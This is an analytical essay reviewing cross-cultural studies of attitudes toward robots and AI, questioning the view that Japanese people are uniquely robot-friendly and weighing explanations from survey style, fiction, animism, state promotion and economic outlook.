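In recent comparisons, Japanese participants were more wary of robots than participants in German-speaking countries, contrary to the popular view. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high and described an encounter with it. The Germans were slightly more willing to have such robots in their city (5.74 out of 7 against 5.44). The Japanese reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and felt more physically threatened (3.27 against 2.52).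 Kanya (2024), in *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, also found that Japanese participants were more uncomfortable than Austrians with a small social robot.

The gaps are modest. The gap for physical threat is about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would feel more threatened than a randomly chosen German about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two groups were identical.

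Even this difference may come partly from how people use rating scales. Zeng and colleagues give average ratings on 16 seven-point measures, including emotion, threat, trust, usefulness and acceptance. The Japanese average is closer to the midpoint than the German one on 13 of them. The Japanese report more fear and disgust, which both groups rate low, but also less joy, surprise and trust, which the Germans rate above the midpoint. Japanese people would produce this pattern if they preferred the middle of a scale, as the high-school students in Sendai did.

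A tendency to answer near the midpoint probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On trust, usefulness and acceptance, the Japanese averages are about four fifths as far from the midpoint as the German ones. On the three measures of threat (physical, emotional and cognitive), they are only about half as far. So the Japanese participants may really have felt a little more threatened, but the raw gap doesn't measure how much more.

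Researchers who find the Japanese wary often suggest that exposure explains it. Bartneck and colleagues guessed that people who see many robots know what robots can't do. The later data don't fit this explanation well. The Japanese in the cleaning-robot study had less experience with robots than the Germans, and among participants in both countries more experience went with slightly more acceptance. MacDorman and colleagues found that academics in Osaka had encountered robots far more often than academics in Indiana, but in each country those with more encounters were slightly more inclined to prefer robots to people. *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots* (Haring, Mougenot and colleagues, 2014) treats media exposure and personal experience as separate influences, which seems wise, since a person can know robots well from television without touching one.

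*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence of the opposite pattern, with Dutch people more negative than Japanese people. It reports two online experiments, each with about 80 Dutch and 80 Japanese people, using the older, 14-item scale. In the first, the average total was 43.6 for the Dutch and 38.0 for the Japanese. After adjustment for age and education, a gap like this would turn up by chance about 5 times in 100. The second experiment gave weaker evidence that the Dutch were more negative, and its reported average totals were almost identical (36.1 for the Dutch and 36.3 for the Japanese).

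The two experiments also found differences on different parts of the scale. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions in the first, and about dealing with robots in person in the second. The countries did not differ in either experiment on the influence of robots on society, the one part of the scale on which Bartneck and colleagues had found the Japanese more worried in 2005. More than half of the Japanese recruits dropped out or gave incomplete data, so those who remained may not be typical even of people who sign up for online studies.

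### Timed sorting tests

People may not report their attitudes accurately. MacDorman and colleagues point out that the Japanese think of themselves as a robot-friendly nation, so a person with no firm opinion may give an answer that fits that reputation. The same person might have misgivings if a robot were turning their own grandmother over in a hospital bed.

An *implicit association test* tries to get round this by measuring speed. Pictures of robots, humans, weapons and harmless objects appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. In one round, robots share a key with weapons, and humans share the other key with harmless objects. In another round, the robots and humans swap keys. Someone who associates robots with weapons should be faster in the first of these rounds. The score is

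D = (average time when robots share a key with harmless objects − average time when robots share a key with weapons) / standard deviation of the times

Suppose a participant averages 980 milliseconds when robots are paired with harmless objects and 900 when they are paired with weapons, with a standard deviation of 400. D is then 80/400, or 0.2. D can range from −2 to 2. Diana and colleagues treat 0.15 as a slight association, 0.35 as a moderate one and 0.65 as a strong one.

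MacDorman and colleagues gave two such tests to academics at Indiana University and Osaka University. The study as a whole had 479 American and 237 Japanese participants. One test used silhouettes of weapons and other objects, and the other used pleasant and unpleasant words. Diana and colleagues used good and bad words with photographs of robots and human faces.

| Association tested | Japanese (D) | Western group (D) |
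|---|---|---|
| Robots with weapons, male academics, Japan and US | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Humans with pleasant words, male academics, Japan and US | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Humans with good words, younger adults, Japan and Netherlands | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Humans with good words, older adults, Japan and Netherlands | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The first two rows include only men because women made up only about one in twenty of the Osaka academics. In every row, a higher score means a less favourable association with robots relative to humans.

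The results for the pleasant and good words show no consistent gap between Japan and the West. All the groups associated good things more closely with humans than with robots. The Dutch score was higher than the Japanese score in one experiment and lower in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Samples of about 80 are too small to rule out a modest gap, but these results give no reason to suspect one, since the difference changed direction between experiments.

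The weapons test is the only one of these that concerns threat. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more strongly. This supports the popular view a little, but both scores are low, and the difference of 0.08 is small on a scale where 0.15 counts as slight.

The meaning of the association is also unclear. MacDorman and colleagues note that in the United States a larger share of robotics funding has gone to defence, while Japan has invested heavily in robots for companionship and care. American academics may have been faster because they knew more about military robots. The test reflects such knowledge as readily as personal feeling. Heavy drinkers, for example, show negative associations with alcohol on the standard test, perhaps because they know that society disapproves of it, but positive ones on a version designed to capture their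 own preferences.

When MacDorman and colleagues asked directly, both Japanese and American participants said that people were more threatening than robots, and the Americans said so more strongly. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that higher rates of violent crime in the United States may have made Americans more wary of people. These answers are compatible with seeing robots as weapons, since someone can hold that view and still believe that the danger comes from whoever uses them. When rating robots alone on a scale from −5 (very threatening) to +5 (very safe), the American men averaged −0.5 and the Japanese men almost exactly zero.

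Diana and colleagues also compared each person's sorting score with their questionnaire answers. Among the Dutch, people with a more negative attitude on the questionnaire tended to show a stronger automatic preference for humans. Among the Japanese, the two were unrelated. Japanese participants may have been more inclined to answer the questionnaire as they thought they should, or one of the two tests may measure something different in Japan. Either way, it is unclear whether Japanese and Dutch scores on these tests measure the same attitude.

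### Cheating a cooperative machine

People's choices when money is at stake depend less on how they use rating scales than their survey answers do. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited online in Japan in 2021 with 604 Americans who had played the same games earlier. Each person played once, against either another human or an AI that they were told had been developed to care about outcomes much as humans do. The AI actually moved at random, with the same chance of cooperating as human players in that role.

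In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points. If the first player continues, the second player chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Both earn more if they cooperate than if neither does, but each earns even more by defecting while the other cooperates. The points were worth small sums of money, two yen each in Japan.

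| Share who cooperated (%) | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI | US, with human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The contrast is clearest for second players in the Trust game, who already know that the other side has cooperated. Three quarters of Americans rewarded a human for cooperating, but only a third rewarded an AI. In Japan, 66 per cent rewarded a human and 56 per cent rewarded an AI. Among people who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

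Karpus and colleagues conclude that the habit of exploiting machines, which other experimenters have found in several Western countries, is absent in Japan. It would be safer to say that the habit is weaker there. The ten-point drop among Japanese second players is not statistically significant, but with fewer than 100 choices in each group, it could easily be real. The evidence that the drop is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger, at least in the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a direct comparison of the two countries found no clear difference among players who expected cooperation.

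The Japanese treated the AI more kindly than Americans did, but the first players' choices are better evidence about fear. A first player who carries on risks their points on what the machine does. If the Japanese feared machines less than Americans do, more of them should have taken that risk, but the shares were almost the same (79 and 78 per cent). Nor did the Japanese trust the AI more. Across the two games, 57 per cent of them expected it to cooperate, against 63 per cent of Americans, a gap too small to be reliable.

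Being kind to machines isn't the same as thinking AI is safe, and it may fit better with thinking AI is dangerous. Andreessen argues that AI is safe because it is a thing, like a toaster. Nobody feels guilty about cheating a toaster, so someone who feels guilty about cheating an AI already partly treats it as an agent with interests. The intuition that AI is dangerous is about agents, so that person has one less reason to dismiss it.

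### Chatbots for company

Psychologists in Canada asked 360 Americans, 310 Japanese people and 314 Chinese people how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a stranger or a friend. Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while Americans strongly preferred the stranger. Japanese participants fell between the two groups in how favourably they rated the chatbot relative to human company. Part of the difference between the Asian and American groups was associated with the Asian participants' greater readiness to see technology as having a mind.

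Participants then read a friendly exchange of messages, after which one party reported feeling very close to the other. Half of them learned that this other party was a chatbot and half that it was a person. Chinese participants approved about equally in both cases, whereas Americans approved less when it was a chatbot. Japanese participants also responded less favorably to the chatbot version than to the human one, by about as much as the Americans did. They were more unnerved than the Americans whichever version they read.

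The Japanese look more open than Americans when they imagine their own conversation with a chatbot, but no more open when they judge someone else's friendship with one. The Chinese seem more enthusiastic than the Japanese, which is a reason not to treat Japan as representative of East Asia. All of the answers concern imagined or written conversations, so we can't tell from them how much anyone would enjoy a real one.

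### From unease to danger

Almost all of these researchers asked about comfort, which, like excitement about AI products, is separate from the intuition that AI is dangerous. A man in Nara may dislike the cleaning robot at the station because it gets in his way, or fear that it will hit him, without having any view about intelligence.

The answers about misuse are somewhat more relevant to danger. When Syrdal and colleagues asked which tasks humanoid robots should not perform, 71 per cent of the British who gave a usable answer named work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, while 59 per cent of the Japanese named other things, including crime and war. But the danger intuition is about what much smarter agents would do themselves, rather than what criminals and armies would do with robots.

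A few statements in the questionnaires come even closer to the danger intuition. One is about something bad happening if robots became living beings. Like that intuition, it is conditional, but living beings needn't be cleverer than we are. It is also one of five statements that make up the score for social influence, along with one about bad influences on children, so we can't tell from a country's average score how many people agreed with the one about living beings.

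The Frankenstein questionnaire also includes a statement about takeover, "I feel that in the future, society will be dominated by humanoid robots". Nomura and colleagues excluded every statement that fitted more than one of their sets, and this one fitted three. It was associated with negative feelings and religious unease, but also with high hopes for robots, so the people who expected robots to dominate were not simply those who disliked them. The exclusion made statistical sense, but it removed the most relevant question from the comparison of Britain and Japan.

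These studies don't support using Japan as proof that only Westerners fear AI. That argument requires the Japanese to be unafraid of robots, but in several comparisons they are at least as uneasy as Germans, Austrians, Dutch people or Americans. Where they seem more at ease, as in the 2014 comparison with Britain, the difference concerns jobs, laziness and children. Japanese unease also isn't evidence that people across cultures share an intuition that AI is dangerous, because feeling awkward with a talking robot isn't a judgement about superhuman agents.

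The participants were also a narrow group of students, academics at two universities, and people who fill in online surveys for small payments. Some of the studies, including the 2014 comparison with Britain, had about 100 people or fewer from each country. Most took place before ChatGPT, when few people had used a machine that could hold a conversation. Existing data may provide some better evidence. Diana and colleagues have put theirs online, so anyone could check whether Dutch and Japanese participants differed on the single statement about robots becoming living beings.

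## Explanations from fiction, religion and history

Many writers assume that East Asians are fonder of intelligent machines than Westerners are, and go straight to explaining why. Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* cites the writer Thomas Ramge, who says that robots are seen as enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China and friends in Japan, though it warns that research may not support this. The usual explanation is that people in these places grew up with different stories and religions. The attitude tests suggest that the difference is smaller than these writers think, at least in Japan. But if the explanation is right, people's intuitions about AI, whether friendly or fearful, may reflect their upbringing more than AI itself.

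### Good by default

Explanations of Western attitudes to AI usually start with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist makes a living creature that murders his brother, his best friend and his bride. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and wipe out humanity. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends a cyborg to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.

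Japanese fiction includes Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952. He is a robot child with feelings who fights evil and saves lives. Another Japanese character, Doraemon, is a robot cat who lives with an ordinary family and rescues their young son from his troubles.

Western and Japanese fiction both have good robots and bad ones. Hayashi (2017), in *Why, While NOT Being Philosophically More Pro-Technology, the Japanese*, therefore claims only that Western robots are bad by default, especially in stories from before 1997, and Japanese ones are good by default. In *Terminator 2*, for instance, a Terminator is the hero only because humans have captured and reprogrammed it.

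Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, use cultivation theory to explain how such stories could shape opinion. According to this theory, people gradually come to expect what they see repeatedly over many years. Someone raised on *Doraemon* would therefore think of a helper when a pollster mentions AI, while someone raised on *The Terminator* would think of a killer. Yam and colleagues add that bad news affects people more than good news, so even a mixture of friendly and hostile robots should leave Westerners wary.

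### Spirits in tools

The religious explanation centres on *animism*, which *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* defines as the belief that living beings, objects and natural elements share an essence that animates them. Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, gives this explanation in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He writes that in Shinto, humans aren't particularly special, and spirits live in rocks, tools, houses and even empty spaces. He quotes Tezuka, who said that the Japanese don't separate man from the world about him and so "accept robots easily".

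Ito also wonders whether the fear of robots comes partly from Western slave owners' fear that the people they oppressed would overthrow them. He says Japan had something like slavery, but never on an industrial scale.

Naho Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006) gives the most detailed version of the argument from animism. She says the Japanese first believed in the spirits of the sun, mountains and trees, and later extended the belief to everyday objects. Owners used to write their name and the date of first use on a tool, and on that date the tool took on a spiritual existence. People still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for burning instead of throwing them away. At New Year some take their cars to a shrine to pray that they won't have an accident. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the success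 of the industry.

Kitano combines this with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she takes to mean the reasonable way to keep order and harmony between people. Everyone has a place in a network of relationships and ought to behave accordingly. A robot gets its place through its owner. If the owner treats it properly, it should respect the owner and behave well.

Frédéric Kaplan's *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004) surveys Western myths and novels about artificial beings alongside features of Japanese culture. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, he thinks our reaction to robots depends on how our society views natural and man-made things. He also described the "Frankenstein syndrome" on which Syrdal and colleagues based their questionnaire.

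Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a centre in Beijing, has argued that Chinese philosophy makes AI less alarming because its main schools don't put humans above nature, which leaves less human status for a clever machine to threaten. Confucians see humanity as a partner of heaven and earth, Daoists advise people to go along with nature instead of mastering it, and Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many.

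*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), a comparison of Chinese and American social media, found more negative attitudes to chatbots and voice assistants in the United States. It suggests "technological animism", the belief that machines can have a soul, as a plausible reason why Chinese users were more positive. This is an interpretation after the fact, since we can't tell from a post praising a chatbot whether its writer holds that belief.

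### From doctrine to danger

Yam and colleagues sort the possible causes into historical, religious and exposure frameworks. Under the historical framework, they note that early societies in both East and West probably believed in spirits throughout nature, and that the two traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. As evidence that such old differences can persist in a secular age, they cite China, where people in regions that traditionally grew rice still think more holistically than people in wheat-growing regions. Although this shows that farming can have a lasting effect on how people think, it doesn't show that animism has had one.

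In their religious explanation, Yam and colleagues contrast Shinto, in whose practices over 80 per cent of Japanese people take part, with the medieval Christian "great chain of being", which ranked rocks lowest, then plants, animals, humans, angels and God. They also compare Mindar, a robot that delivers Buddhist sermons at a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto, with BlessU-2, which read out blessings in a German Protestant church in 2017. BlessU-2 attracted media attention but did not spread. One temple's robot is weak evidence about a whole country, and they accept that robot preachers may go out of fashion in Japan too.

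People are exposed to robots both in the media and in person. Asia has more industrial robots per worker than Europe or the Americas, and Japanese students who had seen a real robot were less negative about robots than those who had not. In a 2010 study, Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean people did. In a 2009 study, Spanish parents were more negative about robots that teach children than Korean and Japanese parents were. These comparisons between countries don't isolate the cause of the differences, because countries such as Germany and Korea differ in many ways besides how many robots people meet.

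To get from a doctrine to a judgement about AI, the account needs a chain of steps:

1. A tradition teaches people either that humans stand apart from everything else or that they belong among it.
2. People who set humans apart treat machines as an out-group, and people generally favour their own group over others.
3. As machines become more capable, they threaten people's jobs and also their sense of being unique.
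4. People who feel threatened in this way judge that AI is dangerous.

Yam and colleagues argue for the first three steps. The fourth is much less secure, because being upset that a machine writes better poems than you isn't the same as thinking it could kill you. Human exceptionalism could also lead to the opposite judgement. Someone convinced that humans are unique may feel sure that no machine will ever match them, which leads easily to the safety intuition. Someone who puts humans and machines on a single scale doesn't have that reason to feel safe. Since human exceptionalism could make people either afraid or complacent, it doesn't explain much until somebody shows which effect is stronger.

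Kitano's version is also about a different kind of thing from the danger intuition, which concerns agents that pursue their own aims. She warns readers not to confuse the spirit of an object with the independent minds that robots have in Western science fiction. In her account, a tool's spirit is tied to its owner, and a robot has an identity of its own only while the owner uses it. This could explain why a Japanese family grows attached to its robot vacuum cleaner, but the family could still dread a machine that nobody owned or controlled. The belief doesn't stop people from seeing ordinary machines as dangerous either, since those who take their cars to a shrine to pray against accidents evidently know that cars can kill.

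### Measuring belief and exposure

If animism or friendly fiction explains a difference between Japan and the West, Japanese people should have more of it. Several studies have checked.

| Study | Animism, or souls in robots | Exposure to robots or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ikari and colleagues | No difference between Japan and the US | No difference |
| Castelo and Sarvary | Japanese credit robots with more soul than Americans do | Japanese see robots in the media less often |
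| Chatbot study of Japan, China and the US | Higher in Japan and China | Highest in China, with Japan and the US level |
| MacDorman and colleagues | – | Higher in Japan than in the US |
| Haring and colleagues | – | Japanese see more robots in the media than Europeans but meet fewer |

The largest of these studies, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people. It measured animism with statements about, for example, handmade objects acquiring part of their maker's soul. It left out the part of the scale about divinity in nature, which was too close to Shinto to be fair to Americans. That is sensible for a comparison, but it may have removed the beliefs that distinguish Japan.

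In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) surveyed about 200 people each in Japan and the United States on whether robots have a soul. On an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", the Japanese averaged 2.93 and the Americans 0.71. Japanese respondents tend to answer near the middle of a scale, which would explain some of this gap. But that habit can't easily explain all of it, because the gap was much smaller for whether robots have a mind (2.97 against 2.25). Together with older surveys of students, these results suggest that Japanese people are more willing to say that objects have souls, though even they mostly doubt that robots do.

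Exposure shows no comparable pattern. Studies differ on whether Japanese people see more robots in the media than Americans do, partly because the researchers asked about different things. Castelo and Sarvary asked about the news, so their results reveal little about exposure to cartoons. Ikari and colleagues suggest that their Japanese respondents underestimated their exposure because they don't think of characters like Doraemon as robots. That may well be true, but it makes it harder to explain how watching Doraemon could have taught them to trust robots.

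Researchers have also tested whether animist beliefs go with warmer attitudes toward robots. Castelo and Sarvary found that people who saw robots as more lifelike were more comfortable with them, while familiarity with robots made no clear difference. Ikari and colleagues asked people how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for instance by firing a pellet gun at it. Japanese people objected more than Americans did, and the more animist they were, the more they objected. More animist Americans objected slightly less. Animism therefore doesn't make people kinder to machines in every culture.

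Ikari and colleagues think the main driver of the difference is *anthropocentrism*, the view that humans are the centre of the world, which Americans endorsed more. Their figures suggest that it explains only a small part. The Japanese scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on concern for robots. The Americans scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, going by the test statistics. Among Americans, each standard deviation of anthropocentrism went with 0.22 less concern. If Americans became only as anthropocentric as the Japanese, one would expect their concern to rise by about

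0.34 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, roughly a seventh of the gap. Among the Japanese, anthropocentrism made very little difference at all.

### Dangerous machines in Japan

Tezuka's work doesn't fit well with the idea that the Japanese simply accept robots. In *Astro Boy*, the scientist who builds the hero to replace his dead son rejects him because he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. In a storyline from the mid-1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight leads a revolt against human cruelty, and Astro Boy joins the robots' side. In *Future*, a volume of Tezuka's *Phoenix* series, people let supercomputers govern their cities, and the computers quarrel and start a nuclear war that destroys humanity. He drew it in the late 1960s, well before *The Terminator*. Even Doraemon faces an invading robot army in a 1986 film.

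Western fiction varies too. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, looks at how people in many parts of the world picture intelligent machines and finds variety within each tradition. One of its essays compares the evil robots of Soviet science fiction with its funny ones. Chinese tradition also includes some unease about machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because, he says, people who use machines develop machine-like hearts.

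Hayashi's distinction allows the reply that a few bad robots don't change what robots are like by default. The reply is fair, and someone could test it by counting how robots behave before anyone tampers with them in a large sample of stories from each country. Without such a count, each side can keep choosing its own examples. The reply also fits badly with the claim that bad images outweigh good ones. If a few killers can make Western audiences wary despite R2-D2, then the Blue Knight and the supercomputers should have had some effect in Japan.

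Animism also has a frightening side, since people who believe in spirits often have reasons to placate them. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット*, the fullest critique of the animism explanation, distinguishes believing that a thing has a soul from being friendly towards it. Someone who hits a flickering television in anger treats it as alive and attacks it. Children in one study abused a robot even though they saw it as more like a person than a machine. Japanese folklore has *tsukumogami*, old tools that acquire a spirit and sometimes take revenge on people. Kureha also cites the historian of religion Ikuo Nakamura, who argues that memorial rites for whales came from awe and fear rather than tenderness.

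Kureha is equally doubtful about the traditional harmony with nature that is supposed to explain the friendliness to machines. Overcutting brought Japan's forests to a crisis twice before the country industrialised. They recovered from the second crisis because the shogunate and villages restricted felling and planted trees for practical reasons. In a survey of how people think of nature, South Koreans tended to see it as a partner, while the Japanese, like Americans, tended to see it as scenery. Chinese people were relatively likely to see it as a resource, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from Chinese philosophy.

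Some proponents fall back on a narrower claim, that humanlike robots threaten Westerners' sense of human uniqueness. Castelo and Sarvary did not find the Japanese more comfortable with robots in general, and in one experiment Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with machine-like ones. But making a robot look more human reduced Americans' comfort much more than it reduced Japanese participants' comfort. This supports the narrower claim, although an earlier experiment found Americans more comfortable than the Japanese with humanlike robots. The claim also concerns only robots' appearance, and the AI that worries Russell or Hinton need not look human.

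### How Japan became a robot-loving country

The idea that the Japanese see souls in machines is more recent than the traditions it appeals to. Kureha traces it to a speech that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at a design conference in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that the gods had begun to live in machines and buildings, and pointed to the New Year decorations that people put on their cars. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, introduced the word "techno-animism" ten years later. *The Meaning of Robots* (2014), from MIGA, an institute at Meiji University, reports that people in Japan gave this sort of explanation when manufacturers were filling their factories with robots. They said that Westerners could not accept a robot as an equal at work, and that the Japanese shared the world with the non-human and named their robots after pop singers.

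Companies and researchers had reasons to like this story. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, found through interviews and observation that Japanese roboticists, including those working on the therapeutic robot seal Paro, invoke Japanese culture both to give their designs a scientific basis and to make it easier for society to accept them. In *ROBOTICS*, Toyota tells customers that Japan's friendly robots continue a tradition of mechanical dolls from the Edo period, and that both are rooted in animism. Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel?*, describes this lineage as something the state, roboticists and consumers built together.

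The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson is more critical of the government's part in it. According to The Japan Society's review of her book, a plan under the prime minister Shinzo Abe described a future in which robots had solved the country's shortage of workers and carers. Robertson compares the plan to wartime right-wing propaganda and calls it "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain, similarly reports that officials, companies, the media and academics present care robots as already safe and reliable, while often overlooking their intended users.

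People can interpret similar events differently depending on which story they believe. The city of Niiza entered Astro Boy in its register of residents, an honour Ito takes as a sign of affection for robots. Robertson discusses a similar case, reported by Kureha, in which the city of Nanto entered the robot Paro in the family register with its inventor as father. Foreigners cannot get such an entry unless they naturalise, even after decades in Japan. Robertson concludes that the Japanese officials favoured whatever belonged to the nation, whether human or robot.

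This doesn't prove the cultural account false. A government can promote an attitude that people already hold, and its promotion can also create sincere new attitudes. But the critics point to a more recent cause of whatever friendliness exists, and it fits the odd Japanese poll results fairly well. Decades of hearing that robots will rescue an ageing country could lead people to expect AI to help Japan, as they did in the 2021 World Risk Poll, without making them excited about AI products. Religious animism doesn't obviously explain that combination.

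### Germany, Thailand and other awkward cases

The cultural account fits some countries well and others badly. Much as it predicts, people in China and South Korea are keen on AI and those in English-speaking countries are nervous. But Germans are about as unlikely as the Chinese to be nervous about AI products, although Germany shares the Christian heritage that supposedly makes machines threatening. Germany also produced *Metropolis* (1927), in which a robot incites workers to destruction. Poles, most of them Catholic, were even less likely than the Japanese to expect a rogue AI program. Israelis are the most likely of 25 publics to be mainly excited, although the Book of Genesis gives humans dominion over other creatures and Jewish folklore has the golem, a clay man who in some versions runs out of control.

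India and Thailand present the opposite problem. Most Thais are Buddhists, and Thai monks bless new cars. At the Hindu festival of Ayudha Puja, Indians honour their tools, vehicles and sometimes their computers, much as Kitano describes people doing in Japan. Indian and Thai children also grow up watching *Doraemon*. If the cultural account were right, people in both countries would be among the least nervous about AI, but more than 60 per cent say that AI products make them nervous. A habit of agreeing with statements could inflate that figure, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap with Germany. Animism and *Doraemon* might make people excited rather than calm, which would fit India and Thailand but not Japan, where both Shinto and *Doraemon* originated and people are the least excited about AI in Asia.

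Religions that set humans above other creatures don't seem to dampen excitement about AI. Ikari and colleagues point out that the Qur'an calls humans God's vice-regents, yet most people in Muslim-majority Indonesia and Malaysia are excited about AI. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christians. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a study in which 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot and then said how humanlike it seemed. Japanese, South Korean, German and American users found it less humanlike than Indonesian, Mexican, Indian, Nigerian, Egyptian and Brazilian users did. Most people in the second group of countries, except India, follow Christianity or Islam. If a religion without a sharp line between humans and things made people see minds in machines, Japanese users should have been in the group that found the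 chatbot more humanlike.

Slavery might help to explain why Americans are so much more nervous about AI than Germans. The blog post *Techno animism versus Replacement Theory* suggests this explanation because Germany, Denmark and Sweden use many robots, which makes Christianity alone an unlikely cause. But Canada and New Zealand never had plantation slavery, and their people are as nervous as Americans or nearly so. Brazil imported far more enslaved Africans than the United States did, and Brazilians are among the most concerned in the Pew survey, as the theory would predict. In the Ipsos poll, however, Latin America is the least nervous region.

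Media exposure could explain the results from English-speaking countries better than religion does, because people there can follow American films and arguments about AI without translation. But no study described here has tested this, and Germans and Poles watch many of the same films. Media exposure does change quickly enough to explain the jump in nervousness after 2022, while religions and folk tales hardly changed in those 18 months. Religions and folk tales also don't easily explain why Greeks over 50 are three times as likely to be mainly concerned as Greeks under 35, unless the young have largely abandoned the tradition.

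Economic circumstances may be a simpler explanation for some of Japan's reputation. Rees, in *Uncanny Valets*, illustrates the contrast between East and West with a 2018 survey in which 65 per cent of Chinese people expected robots and AI to improve their job opportunities. People can form that expectation from what has happened to their own wages. Japanese workers in the 1980s also had an economic reason for calm. Kureha cites the view that they accepted factory robots partly because large companies offered employment for life, so a welder replaced by a machine could expect the firm to find him another job. Kureha adds that this system has since broken down, and that even people who believe robots have souls could resist the next wave of them.

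## Wealth, growth and trust as explanations

Like the Japanese welders with jobs for life, people may judge AI by what they could gain or lose from it and by whom they trust to protect them. These explanations have better data behind them than religion and fiction do, though most of the data are about people's hopes for AI rather than their fears.

### Expecting to gain

In China, 77 per cent of people expect AI to improve their country's economy, compared with 14 per cent in Canada. Ipsos (2026) reports a strong correlation between this expectation and excitement about AI products, and a year earlier Ipsos wrote that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". Americans were more likely than people in any other country in the 2026 poll to think AI would make their economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top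 global concern*, also link the optimism that Public First found in developing countries to hopes of growth and wider opportunity.

Both answers are about AI, so the correlation may partly show one attitude measured twice. Someone who already likes AI will probably also say it is good for the economy. A fairer test would use something that doesn't mention AI, such as how fast a country's economy has grown. Growth alone wouldn't explain attitudes to AI very well, since the American economy has grown faster than the German or Italian one in recent years.

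Ipsos instead thinks the main division is between publics that want to protect the status quo and publics that want to change it, a division only loosely related to national wealth. People in Indonesia, Thailand, South Africa and Colombia are especially willing to say that progress in AI outweighs its harms, but they are also among the most worried about environmental collapse, so they aren't relaxed about every danger. Ipsos suggests that using AI is a newer habit than burning petrol and may be easier to change. Singapore doesn't fit this account well, because Singaporeans have a great deal to protect but most are excited about AI.

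### Richer and poorer countries

The largest comparison of richer and poorer countries is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They classed 17 of the countries, including China, India, Nigeria, Brazil and Poland, as emerging economies, following the International Monetary Fund.

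| Late 2024 | Emerging economies (%) | Advanced economies (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI | 74 | 51 | 23 |
| Optimistic about AI | 82 | 61 | 21 |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 57 | 39 | 18 |
| Have seen or experienced benefits | 82 | 65 | 17 |
| Expect benefits | 90 | 79 | 11 |
| Worried about AI | 56 | 64 | −8 |
| Concerned about its risks | 78 | 79 | −1 |

People in emerging economies are much more hopeful about AI but almost exactly as concerned about its risks. Ipsos, using a different questionnaire, also found that countries differ more in excitement about AI than in nervousness. The risks here included hacking, job loss and misinformation, but not AI escaping human control, so the near-equality in the last row is weak evidence about whether people share the intuition that AI is dangerous.

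Poorer countries may have more to gain from AI. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of healthcare in places with few doctors. A program that reads chest X-rays is a convenience in a Toronto hospital, but it may be the only way to get an X-ray read in a rural clinic without a radiologist.

Emerging economies also have younger populations, but age explains little of the gap. In this survey, 51 per cent of people under 35 trusted AI, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 55 and over. If the emerging countries had 30 percentage points more people in the young group and 30 fewer in the old one, their level of trust would be only about 4 points higher (0.3 × 13), while the actual gap is 18 points. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the differences held when they controlled for age and education.

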